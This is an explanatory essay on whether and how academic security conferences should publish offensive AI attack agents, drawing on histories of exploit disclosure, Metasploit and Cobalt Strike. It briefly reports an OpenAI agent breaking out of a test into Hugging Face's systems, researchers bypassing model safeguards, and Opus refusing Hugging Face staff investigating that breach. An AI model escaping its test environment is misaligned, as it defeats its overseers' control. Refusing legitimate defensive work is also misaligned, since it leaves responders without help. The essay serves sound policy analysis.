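# Norms for publishing offensive AI agent tools at academic security conferences

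## What is an agentic attack framework, and who decides whether it is published?

An agentic attack framework is software in which an AI model repeatedly chooses and carries out steps of an attack on a computer system. The model is usually a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and the person who starts the software may only name a target and a goal. University researchers have been building these programs, or "attack agents", since 2023. Most of these researchers work on penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. They publish papers about their agents, often with the code, and anyone who downloads the code can use it to attack a system without the owner's consent.

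That raises the questions of when it is justified to publish a working attack agent, in what form, and after how long a wait. Security researchers have published dangerous findings for decades, and how much of their experience applies to attack agents depends partly on how the agents work.

### The loop

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers on attack agents. Their definition for choosing which papers to include requires a "perception–action loop", driven by one or more language models, that selects and executes offensive actions against a target.

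In each turn of the loop, the scaffold (the ordinary code, prompts and tool connections around the model) sends the model the goal and a written account of the target so far. The model returns an action, such as a request to find out which machines on a network respond. The scaffold runs that action with a conventional tool, adds the output to the account, and sends the updated account back for the model to choose the next action. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget of time or money.

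Happe and Cito also count systems in which a human must approve each command, since the model still proposes the attack and the software still executes it. A chatbot that only gives advice does not count. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that human approval keeps a well-meaning operator from causing an accident but does not stop a malicious operator, who can approve the harmful commands.

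The division between scaffold and model matters for publication. The scaffold is typically deterministic, meaning the same input produces the same behaviour, but the model is not. Users can also swap the model after the scaffold is released. Happe and colleagues cite cochise, a research prototype whose reported success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. Authors can therefore measure how dangerous their agent is with current models, but people will run it with later ones. Agents also differ from older tools in what they can attack and who can use them.

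### Terms from the older debate

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit that only shows the flaw is real. A patch is the vendor's fix, which protects only the people who install it.

In coordinated disclosure, the customary way to publish a vulnerability, the researcher tells the vendor privately, allows time for a patch, and then publishes. This requires a particular flaw and a particular vendor, and an attack agent is usually tied to neither. Only one of the 54 papers in the audit reported a new vulnerability, which its authors disclosed to the vendor. Coordinated disclosure did not apply to the other 53. Happe and colleagues call responsible disclosure "practically infeasible" for general-purpose agents because there is no single affected party to warn.

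A dual-use tool can serve both defenders and attackers. Mozilla, which had been using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to search its Firefox browser for flaws, counted 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. An attacker who ran the same search first would have had a list of flaws to exploit.

### What a paper can release

A paper on an attack agent has at least six parts that authors can release or withhold separately.

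The idea is the agent's design, meaning how it divides the work, what it remembers between steps, and when it gives up on a path. A paper that conceals this has little left to contribute, so in practice authors who publish a paper include the idea. The measurements cover success rates, costs, and which models did well against which kinds of target. Defenders need these numbers to judge how worried to be, but attackers can also use them to choose which model to pay for.

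Prompts are the written instructions that the scaffold sends to the model. They look harmless beside code, and authors can put them in an appendix, but they may contain much of the method. Sometimes they also include a safeguard bypass, a way to get a model to act despite the measures its provider built in to stop harmful use. Happe and Cito treat publishing offensive prompts without code as a separate category of release, which seems right because some agents consist of little more than prompts.

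Most people who talk about releasing a tool mean releasing its scaffold code. The code saves users from rebuilding the agent from its description, but they must connect it to a capable model before it does anything.

A fine-tuned model is one that the authors have trained further, for example on records of successful attacks. If they publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall the weights. Publishing them gives users a model, which a bare scaffold does not include.

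Run logs record every step the agent took. Other researchers want them in order to check the results, and defenders can study them to learn what an agent's activity looks like on a network. But a complete log may contain a working exploit or details of a real system that the authors withheld elsewhere.

Conferences use the word "artifact" for most of this. USENIX's call for papers for its 2027 security symposium lists source code, datasets, models, benchmarks and scripts as artifacts.

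### How capable the agents had become by late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, builds simulated company networks, or "ranges", and tests whether models can attack them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these ranges, a weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the same work would take a human about 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that the newest models were exceeding that trend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports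 that both OpenAI models solved a harder range in every completed run without human help. That range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer would get from them.

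Given these figures, releasing a working attack agent is a more serious matter than it was in 2023. But the figures are also evidence that much of the capability comes from the model, in which case a published scaffold would add less. AISI used only a simple scaffold for its May estimates, and some models still came close to a perfect score on its longest tasks. AISI also says that the simple scaffold understates what the models can do, so a better one does add something. A good part of the disagreement over release is about how much it adds, which is an empirical question.

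### Who decides

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences rather than in journals. A program committee of fellow researchers reviews full-length papers on a fixed schedule, and the accepted ones appear in the conference's proceedings. Conference publishing suits security well because findings go out of date as vendors patch flaws and attackers change their methods. For the first round of its 2027 symposium, USENIX set a deadline of 25 August 2026 and promised decisions on 3 December, 100 days later. Even this is slow compared with the pace of AI releases, as OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within those 100 days.

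The four leading academic security conferences are the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski, Dralle and colleagues (2026) studied how these four handle research ethics. They chose these conferences because all four stand highest in the CORE ranking of computing conferences and because smaller venues often follow their example.

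Researchers decide first whether to publish their work, and they have the most freedom. They can post a paper and its code the day they finish, before any reviewer has seen either. The law does little to stop them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, exempts systems developed and put into service solely for science, although Happe and colleagues warn that an open-source release might bring an agent back under the Act if regulators classed it as high-risk.

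A university's review board may look at the project before it starts. These boards exist chiefly to protect human participants, and testing an agent against laboratory machines involves none. Happe and Cito judged that ethics review could have been relevant to 10 of their 54 papers, those with human participants or with targets outside the laboratory. Nine of the ten mentioned no review, and the tenth reported a screening that found no need for a board. Four of the nine had only contacted a practice system over the public internet, which makes their omissions less serious. Researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues said that many countries have no such boards. Hantke and colleagues also cite earlier work that found boards often lack the technical knowledge to judge security research.

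The program committee is the first body on this list that sees the finished work and has the expertise to understand it. At USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS, reviewers flag a troubling paper, and one or two members of a research ethics committee then read it, question the authors and make a recommendation. The program chairs decide whether to reject the paper. CCS has no central ethics committee and leaves the matter to the chairs of its subject tracks. USENIX lets its program committee reject a paper on ethical grounds, but it also makes acceptance conditional on the public release of every submitted artifact that can be made public. "Adversarial risk" is one of the reasons it accepts for withholding an artifact.

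Authors can publish without the committee's approval. USENIX lets them post a preprint, a version that has not been through review, while the committee is still deliberating. Much of the research on attack agents is only ever released as preprints. Happe and Cito needed a second search to find preprints that the usual index misses, and that search supplied 19 of their 54 papers.

A model's provider cannot stop a paper, but it can affect whether the published agent works and for whom. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, and Anthropic restricted public access to Mythos Preview altogether. These controls do not extend to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Safeguards can also block legitimate users. After an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging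 Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate the breach. Happe and colleagues report that Opus refused and the staff turned to an open-weight model. Researchers seldom treat providers as a party to the decision to publish. In nine of the audited papers, they had bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentions telling the provider.

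The code host usually acts last. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, explicitly allows dual-use content and assumes that people who post security research mean well. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict access to a project, usually by requiring users to log in, and it removes content only as a last resort. It does not review tools before they are posted or try to remove all the copies afterwards.

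Copies make a release hard to reverse, even for its author. In November 2026 the security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, its AI tool for penetration testing, after attackers abused it. Independent versions built from the same code remained accessible, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The same month, ARTEX's original author appeared to have taken down that AI hacking framework, but for *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people offering it to anyone who wanted to download it.

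## What did the debates over publishing exploits establish?

Through the 1990s and 2000s, security researchers and vendors argued over how much to publish about software flaws. They often misunderstood each other because "disclosure" could mean announcing that a flaw exists, explaining how it works, or releasing code that exploits it. Attackers can use an announcement to decide where to look and an explanation to skip the analysis. If they have working code, they may not need to understand the flaw at all.

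### Why researchers began to publish

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote in his newsletter, Crypto-Gram, that in the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told the vendor quietly and waited. After 1988 they could send it to CERT, a clearinghouse that verified the report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was available. Because CERT waited for a fix, a vendor could keep a flaw secret by not fixing it. According to Schneier, many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened or smeared researchers who wanted to go public.

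Frustrated researchers began posting their findings on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where customers, journalists and attackers could read them at once. This became known as full disclosure. Schneier credited it with getting vendors that had belittled flaws to fix them as fast as they could. He was well placed to judge but offered no measurements, and vendors had other reasons to improve as more of their customers went online.

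### Culp's case against "information anarchy"

Microsoft's best-known answer came from Scott Culp, who managed its Security Response Center. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), he attacked the practice of "deliberately publishing explicit, step-by-step instructions for exploiting security vulnerabilities". He cited five recent worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Each used a flaw for which someone had published instructions, and the worms used the published techniques, in some cases with the same file names and identical exploit code.

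This is good evidence that the worms' authors copied. It doesn't show how many worms they would have written without help, and Culp conceded that skilled authors could still write them. He claimed that publication allowed "relative novices" to build highly destructive worms. This is a claim about uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the published material than with what was already available.

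Culp also answered three arguments for publishing exploit details. The first was that the details helped administrators protect their systems. He replied that administrators need the fix and can apply it without knowing how the flaw works, just as people take aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. The second was that publication put pressure on vendors. Culp warned that vendors would find other ways to protect their customers if openness about flaws always led to attacks. The third was that exploits spurred users to patch. He pointed out that vendors had released patches for the flaws before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and few people had installed them.

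I would put most weight on the last reply, though it makes compromise with Culp harder. If the patches were already out, a rule that researchers must wait for a patch would not have stopped these worms. The damage came during the patch gap, the time between when a fix is released and when users install it. Culp wanted researchers to withhold the instructions even after the patch, and to publish only which products were affected, how much harm an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. But skilled attackers can often find a flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch, so withholding the instructions would mainly have slowed less skilled attackers.

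### Schneier's reply

Schneier described the danger from a flaw as a graph over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw and jumps when someone writes an exploit, because the exploit is easy to copy and lets unskilled people attack too. It falls after the patch but never reaches zero. He called the area under this curve the "window of exposure". People keep flaws secret to hold the curve down, or publish them to make the vendor patch sooner.

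Schneier thought that publication had to include details, because a vendor can deny a flaw that is announced vaguely and can call a flaw theoretical if it is explained without code. His example was Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's HDCP video encryption but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical and maintained that the system was secure, so customers had to trust either Ferguson or Intel. Schneier also argued that people could verify a patch only with demonstration code.

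Some of the benefits of publishing exploit code are also possible without releasing it to everyone. A researcher can privately give the vendor a working exploit to test the patch against. Public code is more useful to outsiders, such as customers who doubt the vendor's word and other researchers who want to check or extend the work.

Supporters of full disclosure also argued that attackers may already know about a flaw when a researcher finds it. Sometimes they do, but attackers vary in skill. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. The best attackers may well have known about a flaw already, but Culp was worried about the less skilled ones.

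Schneier and Culp agreed more than their reputations as opponents suggest. Schneier wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' warning and then publish on the promised date. He opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when nobody could easily fix the flaws and exploiting them would do serious harm. He also thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits.

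People still disagreed about publishing the explanation and the demonstration code. Schneier admitted that the line between a demonstration and a weapon was unclear. People had vilified Dan Farmer for writing SATAN, a program that looked for weaknesses in networks, but by 2001 administrators were buying products that did much the same thing. When in doubt, Schneier preferred to get information to the people who needed it, even if attackers got it too.

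### How often researchers publish code, and who gains

Neither man had figures on exploit code. Later researchers could count it, because most known flaws now receive an entry in a public catalogue, the CVE list. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) searched two common public repositories for exploit code matching 75,807 catalogued flaws from a six-year period, and found it for 3,164. About 4.1% of flaws had public exploit code within 365 days. When code did appear, the median time was two days, although a minority of late exploits raised the mean to 91.

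More recent figures are similar. The security company Tenable reports in *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* that 2.6% of 63,862 flaws catalogued between January 2024 and September 2025 had a public proof of concept. For 56% of those, it appeared in less than seven days. The lower share may not be a real decline, since the two counts used different sources and there had been little time for anyone to publish exploit code for the newest flaws. Either way, the argument over exploit code concerns a small minority of flaws, and a decision to delay publication has to be made almost immediately.

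It is harder to measure whether the code then helps attackers or defenders. The largest attempt comes from Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first and supplied data to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, for a series of reports. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) covers 473 flaws catalogued in 2019 that attackers had exploited. It compares the share of vulnerable machines that defenders had fixed with the share of eventual target organisations that attackers had reached. Attackers were ahead for about 9 of the 15 months studied. When exploit code came out before the patch, they were ahead for 12 months, and exploitation came 47 days earlier on average.

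The analysts saw three possible explanations. Early code might prompt earlier fixes, it might only help defenders detect attacks that were already happening, or it might cause attacks to happen earlier. They tested these in Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), with scan data from nearly 500 organisations and almost 60,000 flaws catalogued since 2017. Exploitation now came 98 days earlier when code preceded the patch, though the analysts warn against reading much into the increase from 47 days, because the gap grows with the length of the period studied. Fixes took longer, averaging 63 days when code came first and 53 when the patch did. Detection signatures, the patterns that security products use to recognise an attack, also came out more slowly when code came first.

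Kenna concluded that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders, and said it had ruled out every other hypothesis for the shift. I think this is too strong. The 98 days are measured from the release of the patch. If a vendor is slow to produce one, exploit code is more likely to come out first, and exploitation will also come earlier relative to the patch, even if the code made no difference. The comparison of fixing times has a similar problem, because it starts when the flaw enters the catalogue, and users can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet. Researchers may also publish early because attackers are already using the flaw. The data are observational and can't separate these possibilities from the effect of the code.

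Still, the findings count against one argument for early release, that published exploits spur users to patch. Kenna's data show no sign that flaws with early exploit code were fixed faster. Culp had made the same point, citing five worms.

The seventh volume also compares flaws with and without public code, regardless of when the code appeared. Among exploited flaws, those with code saw nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity, across six times as many organisations. By the report's figures, attackers exploited about 20% of the flaws that had public code and under 3% of the rest. But people write exploits for the flaws that look most useful, and attackers choose targets in the same way, so much of this difference could exist even if no code were published. Public code also makes attacks easier to recognise, which may add to the difference. About two thirds of the exploited flaws had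 no known public code.

The evidence against publishing code before a patch is fairly good, though weaker than Kenna presents it. There is much less evidence about publishing code some time after a patch, which is the case that matters most for the usual practice today.

### The Megamos injunction

In 2013 an English court stopped academics from publishing an explanation of weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip used in the keys of many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo cars. The chip is part of an immobiliser, which keeps the engine from starting unless the right key is present. Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands had found the weaknesses with Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) say in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* that they took up the subject because police had told them of unexplained car thefts.

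The researchers told the chip's manufacturer, EM Microelectronic, about their findings in November 2012, nine months before their paper was due to appear at the USENIX Security Symposium. EM reacted slowly, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Volkswagen learned of the paper on 23 May 2013. It asked the researchers to remove the sensitive details and went to court when they refused. On 25 June Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, an order that holds until a full trial.

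The order depended on how the researchers had learned the chip's secret algorithm. As York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* explains, English case law did not treat reverse engineering a product one has bought as a misuse of confidential information. But these researchers had taken the algorithm from software for a commercial device called Tango Programmer, and the carmaker's side had cast enough doubt on that software's legitimacy that the judge thought a claim for breach of confidence would probably succeed at trial. He then decided that "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars" outweighed academic free speech.

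Critics objected to the ruling's reasoning and tone. A commentary quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2013) complained that the ruling cast the academics as having jeopardised millions of cars because they would not wait a little longer. Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013), a blog post from the university's technology policy centre, criticised the belief that only "constructive" security research has value. It argues that most systems turn out to be vulnerable, so designers need detailed studies of how they fail.

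A court in another country might have decided differently. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, Dutch judges had earlier refused to ban a Radboud paper on the country's public transport card, partly because the university had followed responsible disclosure rules. Volkswagen could sue in England because Garcia had moved to Birmingham.

The authors withdrew the paper, and Verdult gave a talk at the 2013 symposium that omitted the paper's technical core. USENIX published the paper in 2015 with one sentence removed. According to the security company Bitdefender, Verdult told Bloomberg that the sentence explicitly described a component. Bitdefender also reports that the software containing the algorithm had been on the internet since 2009.

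It is unclear what the two-year delay achieved. It held back thieves who might have learned from the paper, but not those who knew about the software. The carmakers had issued no recall or patches by the end of August 2015, according to The Next Web (2015). The injunction probably also delayed some protective advice, because the paper proposes a measure that car owners with the right equipment could take against one of its attacks.

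### GitHub and the Exchange flaws

The dispute over publishing exploit code intensified again in March 2021. On 2 March, Microsoft patched a set of flaws in its email server, Exchange, that attackers were already exploiting. About a week later, a researcher posted a proof-of-concept exploit for them on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub removed it within hours, saying the code was for a recently disclosed flaw under active attack.

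Many security researchers were angry that GitHub removed the code. A patch was available, so publishing the code was acceptable by the usual custom, and GitHub had long hosted exploits for other companies' products. To these critics, the removal looked like Microsoft, GitHub's owner, protecting itself. Others defended the removal because tens of thousands of Exchange servers were still unpatched and anyone could have used the code to attack them. This was the same patch gap that Culp had described. The attacks on Exchange had also begun before the code was published, which showed that criminals don't always need a researcher's code.

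GitHub released draft rules for public comment in April and adopted a revised version in June. The new policy allows dual-use code but forbids using GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss. Under this rule, a researcher may post an exploit for others to study, but no one may use a GitHub project to deliver malware to victims.

The policy's exception for widespread abuse applies only when an ongoing attack is using GitHub itself to deliver the exploit or malware. An attack that uses the same flaw but is delivered from elsewhere doesn't qualify. GitHub also promises to contact the project's owner where possible, keep restrictions temporary where feasible, and hear appeals.

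As I read it, the new wording would make the Exchange removal hard to justify. Attackers had been exploiting the flaws before the proof of concept existed, and GitHub's stated reason was that the flaw was under attack, not that attackers were using its site. If the exception did apply, though, GitHub could again remove the code. The researcher had posted it as a "gist", a short file outside a full project, and the policy gives gists as an example of content that GitHub can't put behind a login and may have to remove.

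### The settlement and its assumption

By then most researchers had accepted coordinated disclosure, usually with a deadline after which they publish even without a patch. The deadline keeps a vendor from using the private report to hide the problem, though its proper length is still disputed. Once the patch is out, researchers may usually publish exploit code as well. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (2025), an earlier paper by Happe and Cito, notes that the industry now prefers the name "coordinated disclosure" to "responsible disclosure" because the older name implied that every other way of publishing was irresponsible.

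This procedure combined the private warning that Culp wanted with the fixed date that Schneier wanted. It assumes one flaw, with one owner who can fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publication often favours defenders when that is true. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws are also usually easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers are more likely to find them without the researcher's help.

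The argument for publishing is weaker when a fix is slow or expensive. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. By his own account, no simple and fully effective remedy existed short of replacing the master-key system. The Megamos chip posed a similar problem. It had one manufacturer, but many carmakers had built it into their vehicles, and a software update could not fix the keys drivers already had.

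Tools that work against many targets don't fit the procedure at all. Attack agents are only the latest example. Security companies and hobbyists routinely publish programs that automate a whole technique, such as attacking websites through their databases. Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, is a mixed case because each exploit concerns a particular vendor's product but the framework as a whole does not. Happe and Cito's 2025 paper recommends that researchers privately report any new flaw their AI agent finds but release the agent itself as they would a conventional tool. The private report can get that flaw fixed, but the agent can still be used to find others.

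## What happened when Metasploit and its successors were released?

Coordinated disclosure did not cover general-purpose attack tools, so their developers decided for themselves whether to release them. One of the earliest public arguments over such a decision was about SATAN, a network scanner, and later disputes repeated much of it.

### SATAN

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, on 5 April 1995. It examined the services that computers on a network offered, such as file sharing, and reported the weaknesses it recognised. The CERT Coordination Center described it as a testing and reporting tool. An intruder could use its report to decide where to attack, though SATAN itself didn't break into anything.

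Before SATAN was released, Paul Cubbage of the research firm Dataquest compared releasing it to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses". Donn Parker, a veteran security consultant, expected the internet to be "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy". Culp used the phrase "information anarchy" in his title six years later. Farmer himself predicted "serious damage to some people", but he thought the tool would push administrators into fixing known flaws. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026) collects these predictions and compares the alarm over SATAN with the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. A free-speech group sponsored the article.

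Farmer was then in charge of security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. In Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014), Farmer recalls that a vice president and lawyers gave him four choices shortly before the release: limit SATAN to the company's customers, turn it into a company product, drop the release, or leave. He recalls leaving, but the Los Angeles Times article *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired* reported that the company dismissed him after considerable pressure to discipline him. Limiting the tool to customers would have been a gated release, in which only approved people receive it. That might have come too late, since Farmer had told the New York Times that the hacker Kevin Mitnick had already stolen a copy.

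People downloaded SATAN more than 10,000 times within a few weeks. A month after the release, Parker conceded that the disaster had not happened, though he still expected it. The CERT Coordination Center later warned users about smaller problems, namely that SATAN could disclose a password and that modified copies were circulating.

The internet survived, so Parker was wrong. Farmer's own prediction that some people would be harmed is harder to check, because nobody seems to have counted the break-ins that began with a SATAN scan. The benefits he hoped for were also incomplete, since he still found unpatched flaws when he used SATAN to survey thousands of websites in 1996.

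### Metasploit

HD Moore released Metasploit at the end of 2003. It went further than SATAN because it could break in.

An attack of this kind combines an exploit, which uses a flaw to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing, with a payload, which is the code that then runs. A payload might, for example, give the attacker a command line on the machine. Stand-alone exploits often had both parts in one program. Metasploit made them separate modules with a common interface, so new exploits could use existing payloads. Ten exploits and ten compatible payloads give users 100 combinations from 20 modules.

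With Metasploit, users no longer had to understand the flaw they were exploiting. They chose an exploit, a payload and a target, and the framework put them together. Schneier had called it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use exploits, and Metasploit distributed a growing collection of them for free. Companies with money could already buy similar products, Core Impact and Canvas. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier's *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (2007) quotes the remark that Metasploit "simply brought this capability to the masses" from a survey that ranked it fifth among all security tools. The main objection to Metasploit was that it suited "script kiddies", who run attack programs without any expertise. According to Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, security people agreed by then that it was probably the tool best suited to them.

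Metasploit gave defenders a common way to prove that a flaw mattered. When a scanner reports that a server appears vulnerable, the server's owner can reply that the risk is theoretical. A tester who takes control of the server with Metasploit settles the argument, and can check the repair later by running the same module again. Researchers could already write their own demonstration code, but Metasploit let testers demonstrate many flaws without writing any. According to the survey, it also saved people from searching the internet for attack code "of dubious quality", which is a real danger to a tester working on a client's machines.

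The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009, kept the framework free and open-source, and sold paid editions alongside it. Metasploit is now a standard part of penetration testing, and courses teach students to use it. People have argued over whether to teach attack techniques at all. Happe and colleagues cite two papers that both concluded that competent defenders need this training and proposed safeguards such as codes of conduct, supervision and certification.

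Commercial success and a place in the curriculum show that professionals found Metasploit useful. They don't show how much it helped attackers.

### Metasploit in attack traces

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier tried to measure attackers' use of Metasploit with honeypots, decoy machines that researchers run only to record attacks. Their data covered four years and came from about 50 sites, each with three decoys, in 30 countries. The honeypot project had already sorted the attacking addresses into about 150,000 clusters. The addresses in a cluster had behaved so similarly that the machines using them were probably running the same program.

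In a laboratory, the researchers launched the exploits in version 2.7 of Metasploit against identical decoys and recorded the traffic. About 19,000 clusters in the database matched these recordings. Many of the matches were probably coincidences, since unrelated programs can probe a machine in the same way, so the researchers looked for clusters whose activity jumped around the release of the matching module. Their strictest filter left 700, and two looser ones added about 1,380. Together these make up 1.4% of all the clusters, though their share of the attacks may differ.

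In the 700 clusters, attacks peaked the day after a module's release and had mostly stopped a day or two later. The researchers had expected a slow rise and fall as word spread among script kiddies. They concluded that well-organised groups were watching for new modules and immediately trying them out across the world.

This is good evidence that some attackers adopted new modules within a day, but much weaker evidence that script kiddies did not use them. The strictest filter removed every cluster whose busiest day was more than five days from the module's release, so it would have excluded a slow spread among amateurs from the curve. Decoys of this kind also mostly catch attacks that sweep large parts of the internet, so they would miss an amateur who used Metasploit against one chosen victim.

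Some of the attacks began shortly before the module's official release, so that release can't have enabled them. Those attackers either had working code from another source or had obtained the module early.

### Litvak's map of public tools

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, looked for public attack tools inside malware (Litvak 2020, *VB2020*). Litvak compiled dozens of open-source libraries into every code pattern they could produce, then searched Intezer's database for those patterns. A match meant that a malware author had probably reused the public code.

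According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), the search covered 80 projects, millions of malware samples, and thousands of samples that security companies had attributed to groups. Litvak added 29 script-based tools from published reports. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a larger total of 129 tools.

Litvak found that attackers at every level, from ordinary criminals to government-backed groups, used public tools. The most popular were libraries that load code directly into a computer's memory and remote access tools, which let an attacker control a machine from elsewhere. The least skilled attackers pasted in code without understanding it, and often forgot to remove text that revealed its origin. More capable criminals understood the code and customised it, and the most sophisticated groups built it into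 their own toolsets or made subtle use of whole frameworks. Turla, for instance, had used Metasploit for two years to gain its first access to victims. If an attempt failed, investigators found only traces of a tool that anyone could have used.

Attackers seldom used public credential stealers. Litvak believes this was because underground forums offered better ones. Attackers also seldom used public tools that required deeper understanding to operate, even when the tools were clearly capable.

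A tool's popularity among attackers doesn't show how much it helped them. A code match can show that a gang copied a public library, but not whether copying it saved a year's work or an afternoon's. The evidence on credential stealers suggests that attackers can get tools elsewhere when public ones are poor. But attackers also neglect difficult tools, which suggests that ease of use matters to them, and a tool's developer can control how easy it is to use.

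### Cobalt Strike

Unlike Metasploit, which anyone can download, Cobalt Strike is a commercial product whose owner vets buyers, so its history shows what can happen to an attack tool under gated release. Raphael Mudge developed it in 2012 to work with Metasploit and other tools. Penetration testers use it to imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. Its Beacon program runs on the compromised machine and gives the operator remote access.

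Criminals got Cobalt Strike by "cracking" older versions (removing the protections against unlicensed use) and sharing the copies. The UK's National Crime Agency says that pirated copies had been gaining a reputation among criminals as the "go-to" intrusion tool since the mid-2010s. The legal product's free training guides and videos also helped them use it with little skill or money.

Recorded Future's *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020* describes a scan of the internet that found more than 10,000 control servers, the machines from which attackers direct their malware, that year. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that Cobalt Strike, a gated tool, was the most common, with 1,441 servers, followed by Metasploit, a free one, with 1,122. Together they made up about a quarter of the total.

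Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware families associated with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. These attacks delayed test results and chemotherapy. Microsoft also saw groups acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies.

On 31 March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra (which owns Cobalt Strike) and Health-ISAC (a group through which health organisations share security information) to disrupt the criminals' servers. They could notify internet providers and national response teams, who would help take the servers offline. The case included a copyright claim over the altered software. Merely copying Metasploit could not have led to such a claim, because its licence allows copying.

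Police were also working against the pirated copies, which the National Crime Agency had spent more than two and a half years identifying and monitoring with foreign police forces and private companies. In one week of June 2024, the operation targeted 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It also said that the partners had seized more than 200 domains, and that the average time between detecting a copy and taking it down was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

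Fortra gave neither the starting number nor its counting method, and it had an interest in reporting good news. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) still ranked Cobalt Strike first among offensive security tools and found that law enforcement often had only a temporary effect. The company's *2025 Year in Review* ranked it first again. The 80% fall and these rankings can both be right only if Cobalt Strike started far ahead of its rivals or the two companies counted different things.

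Server counts can also change for odd reasons. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a sharp, brief jump in December 2025 that came from address space one organisation had newly acquired. A scan that finds a control server may not show whether it belongs to a criminal or a licensed tester.

By 2026 Cobalt Strike had lost its lead in at least one count of control servers. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) ranked Sliver, a free open-source alternative, first after a 58% rise. Some attackers may have switched, but the total number of control servers in that count fell by 30%, so Sliver did not replace everything that disappeared.

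### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

Litvak published his map during a long and often bitter argument among security practitioners, much of it on Twitter, over whether to release offensive security tools at all.

Opponents said that free tools subsidise criminals. A gang that downloads a remote access tool doesn't have to find programmers and keep paying them to build one, so it can spend the money on something else. *Adding to the Dialogue*, a blog post by the practitioner daniel-infosec, concentrated on attackers who want money, for whom the subsidy argument is strongest. Litvak told The Daily Swig that government-backed groups can put far more resources into an operation, which gives ordinary criminals more reason to use public tools. Public tools also help attackers hide, as they did for Turla.

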